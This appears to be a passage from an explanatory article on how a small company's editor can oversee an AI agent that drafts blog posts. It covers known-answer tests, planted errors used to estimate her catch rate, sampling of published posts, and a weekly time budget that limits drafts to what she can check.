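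Factchequeado, which serves Spanish-speaking audiences in the United States, has a chatbot called Chat Migrante. Factchequeado negotiated regular automated tests with the chatbot's supplier and runs its own evaluations every two weeks. The chatbot draws only on selected official sources and the organisation's own journalism. Frequent tests are especially important because no editor checks its answers before users see them.

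The payroll company could copy this with little effort. It could write 20 questions with known answers, including the current filing deadline, and ask the agent those questions once a month and after any change of model. An answer of "31 March" would then reveal the outdated guidance before it reached a draft. Someone has to keep the known answers up to date, or the same mistake will pass the test.

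Reviews should also look for patterns across many drafts. James Fletcher, the BBC's head of responsible AI, told Sharma that nobody can tell from one translation whether a system overuses male pronouns, but that the pattern will be visible across 10,000. The blog produces about 500 drafts a year, which is enough to reveal a strong slant. For example, if a third of the company's customers run restaurants, random selection would leave them out of 12 proposed customer stories in a row less than 1 percent of the time.

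### Finding out what the editor misses

An editor can't tell from her own corrections how many faults she has missed. A colleague can estimate the number by adding one draft with a known error to her queue each week. If she approves it, the software must block publication and should tell her about the error straight away so that she can learn from it.

Suppose that over 50 weeks she catches 35 of the 50 planted errors, or 70 percent, and also corrects 35 real ones. If real errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, the drafts contained about 50 real errors, and about 15 reached readers. This estimate is rough, because with 50 tests her true catch rate could plausibly be from 56 to 81 percent. After three months, with nine of 13 caught, the range would be 42 to 87 percent. A large publisher could run enough tests in a week to match the precision the blog reaches in a year.

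The kind of error planted matters even more than the number. If the colleague plants swapped digits but the agent's real mistakes come from misunderstood rules, the test will make the editor look far better at catching those mistakes than she is. The colleague should therefore plant errors like those in the log, such as a deadline taken from last year's guidance.

Researchers routinely plant errors, as Beck and colleagues did with their emissions figures, but in a workplace, an editor who expects to lose her job for missing a planted error may query everything, including correct statements. The company should use the test results to adjust the number of drafts and the design of the gate, and should tell her in advance that tests will appear.

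Sampling published posts can find kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. A payroll specialist might check two randomly chosen posts a month from beginning to end. If she found no errors in 24 posts over a year, the company could be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 12 percent of its posts contained an error she would recognise. That is modest assurance for 24 thorough checks, so a small blog should probably sample only its posts on tax and law.

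### Ten drafts become seven

Each of these safeguards takes time that the editor could spend reading drafts. Scroll limited its AI-assisted output because the extra work was straining staff. Raghu told Sharma that they were becoming fatigued from having to go "with this fine-tooth comb" over text they would otherwise have been comfortable publishing. Sharma reports no measurement of whether the limit has reduced errors. There is still a reason for the limit, since the other safeguards don't help with a draft that nobody has time to read.

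The payroll editor's 360 minutes might go as follows.

| Task | Minutes a week |
|---|---|
| Listing her own topics before seeing the agent's | 15 |
| Making notes before reading three drafts on tax or law | 15 |
| Checking those three drafts | 180 |
| Checking four routine drafts | 104 |
| Checking one draft with a planted error | 26 |
| Reviewing logs, prompts and sources | 20 |
| Total | 360 |

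She can publish seven posts a week instead of ten. She would need another 78 minutes to publish all ten with the same care, and the company may well consider that time worth paying for. It could also drop the planted draft and publish an eighth post, but then it wouldn't know whether her checks worked.

A limit on the number of drafts could conflict with the stricter gate, because an editor under pressure to fill seven places would find it easier to choose seven product tips. A limit in minutes avoids this by letting the agent propose any mix of drafts until their expected checking time reaches the 284 minutes the editor has for real drafts.

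The software should stop the agent from writing more drafts when the editor can't keep up. If the agent writes ten drafts a week and the editor can check only seven, 39 unread drafts will be waiting after three months, and someone will probably suggest approving them all at once.
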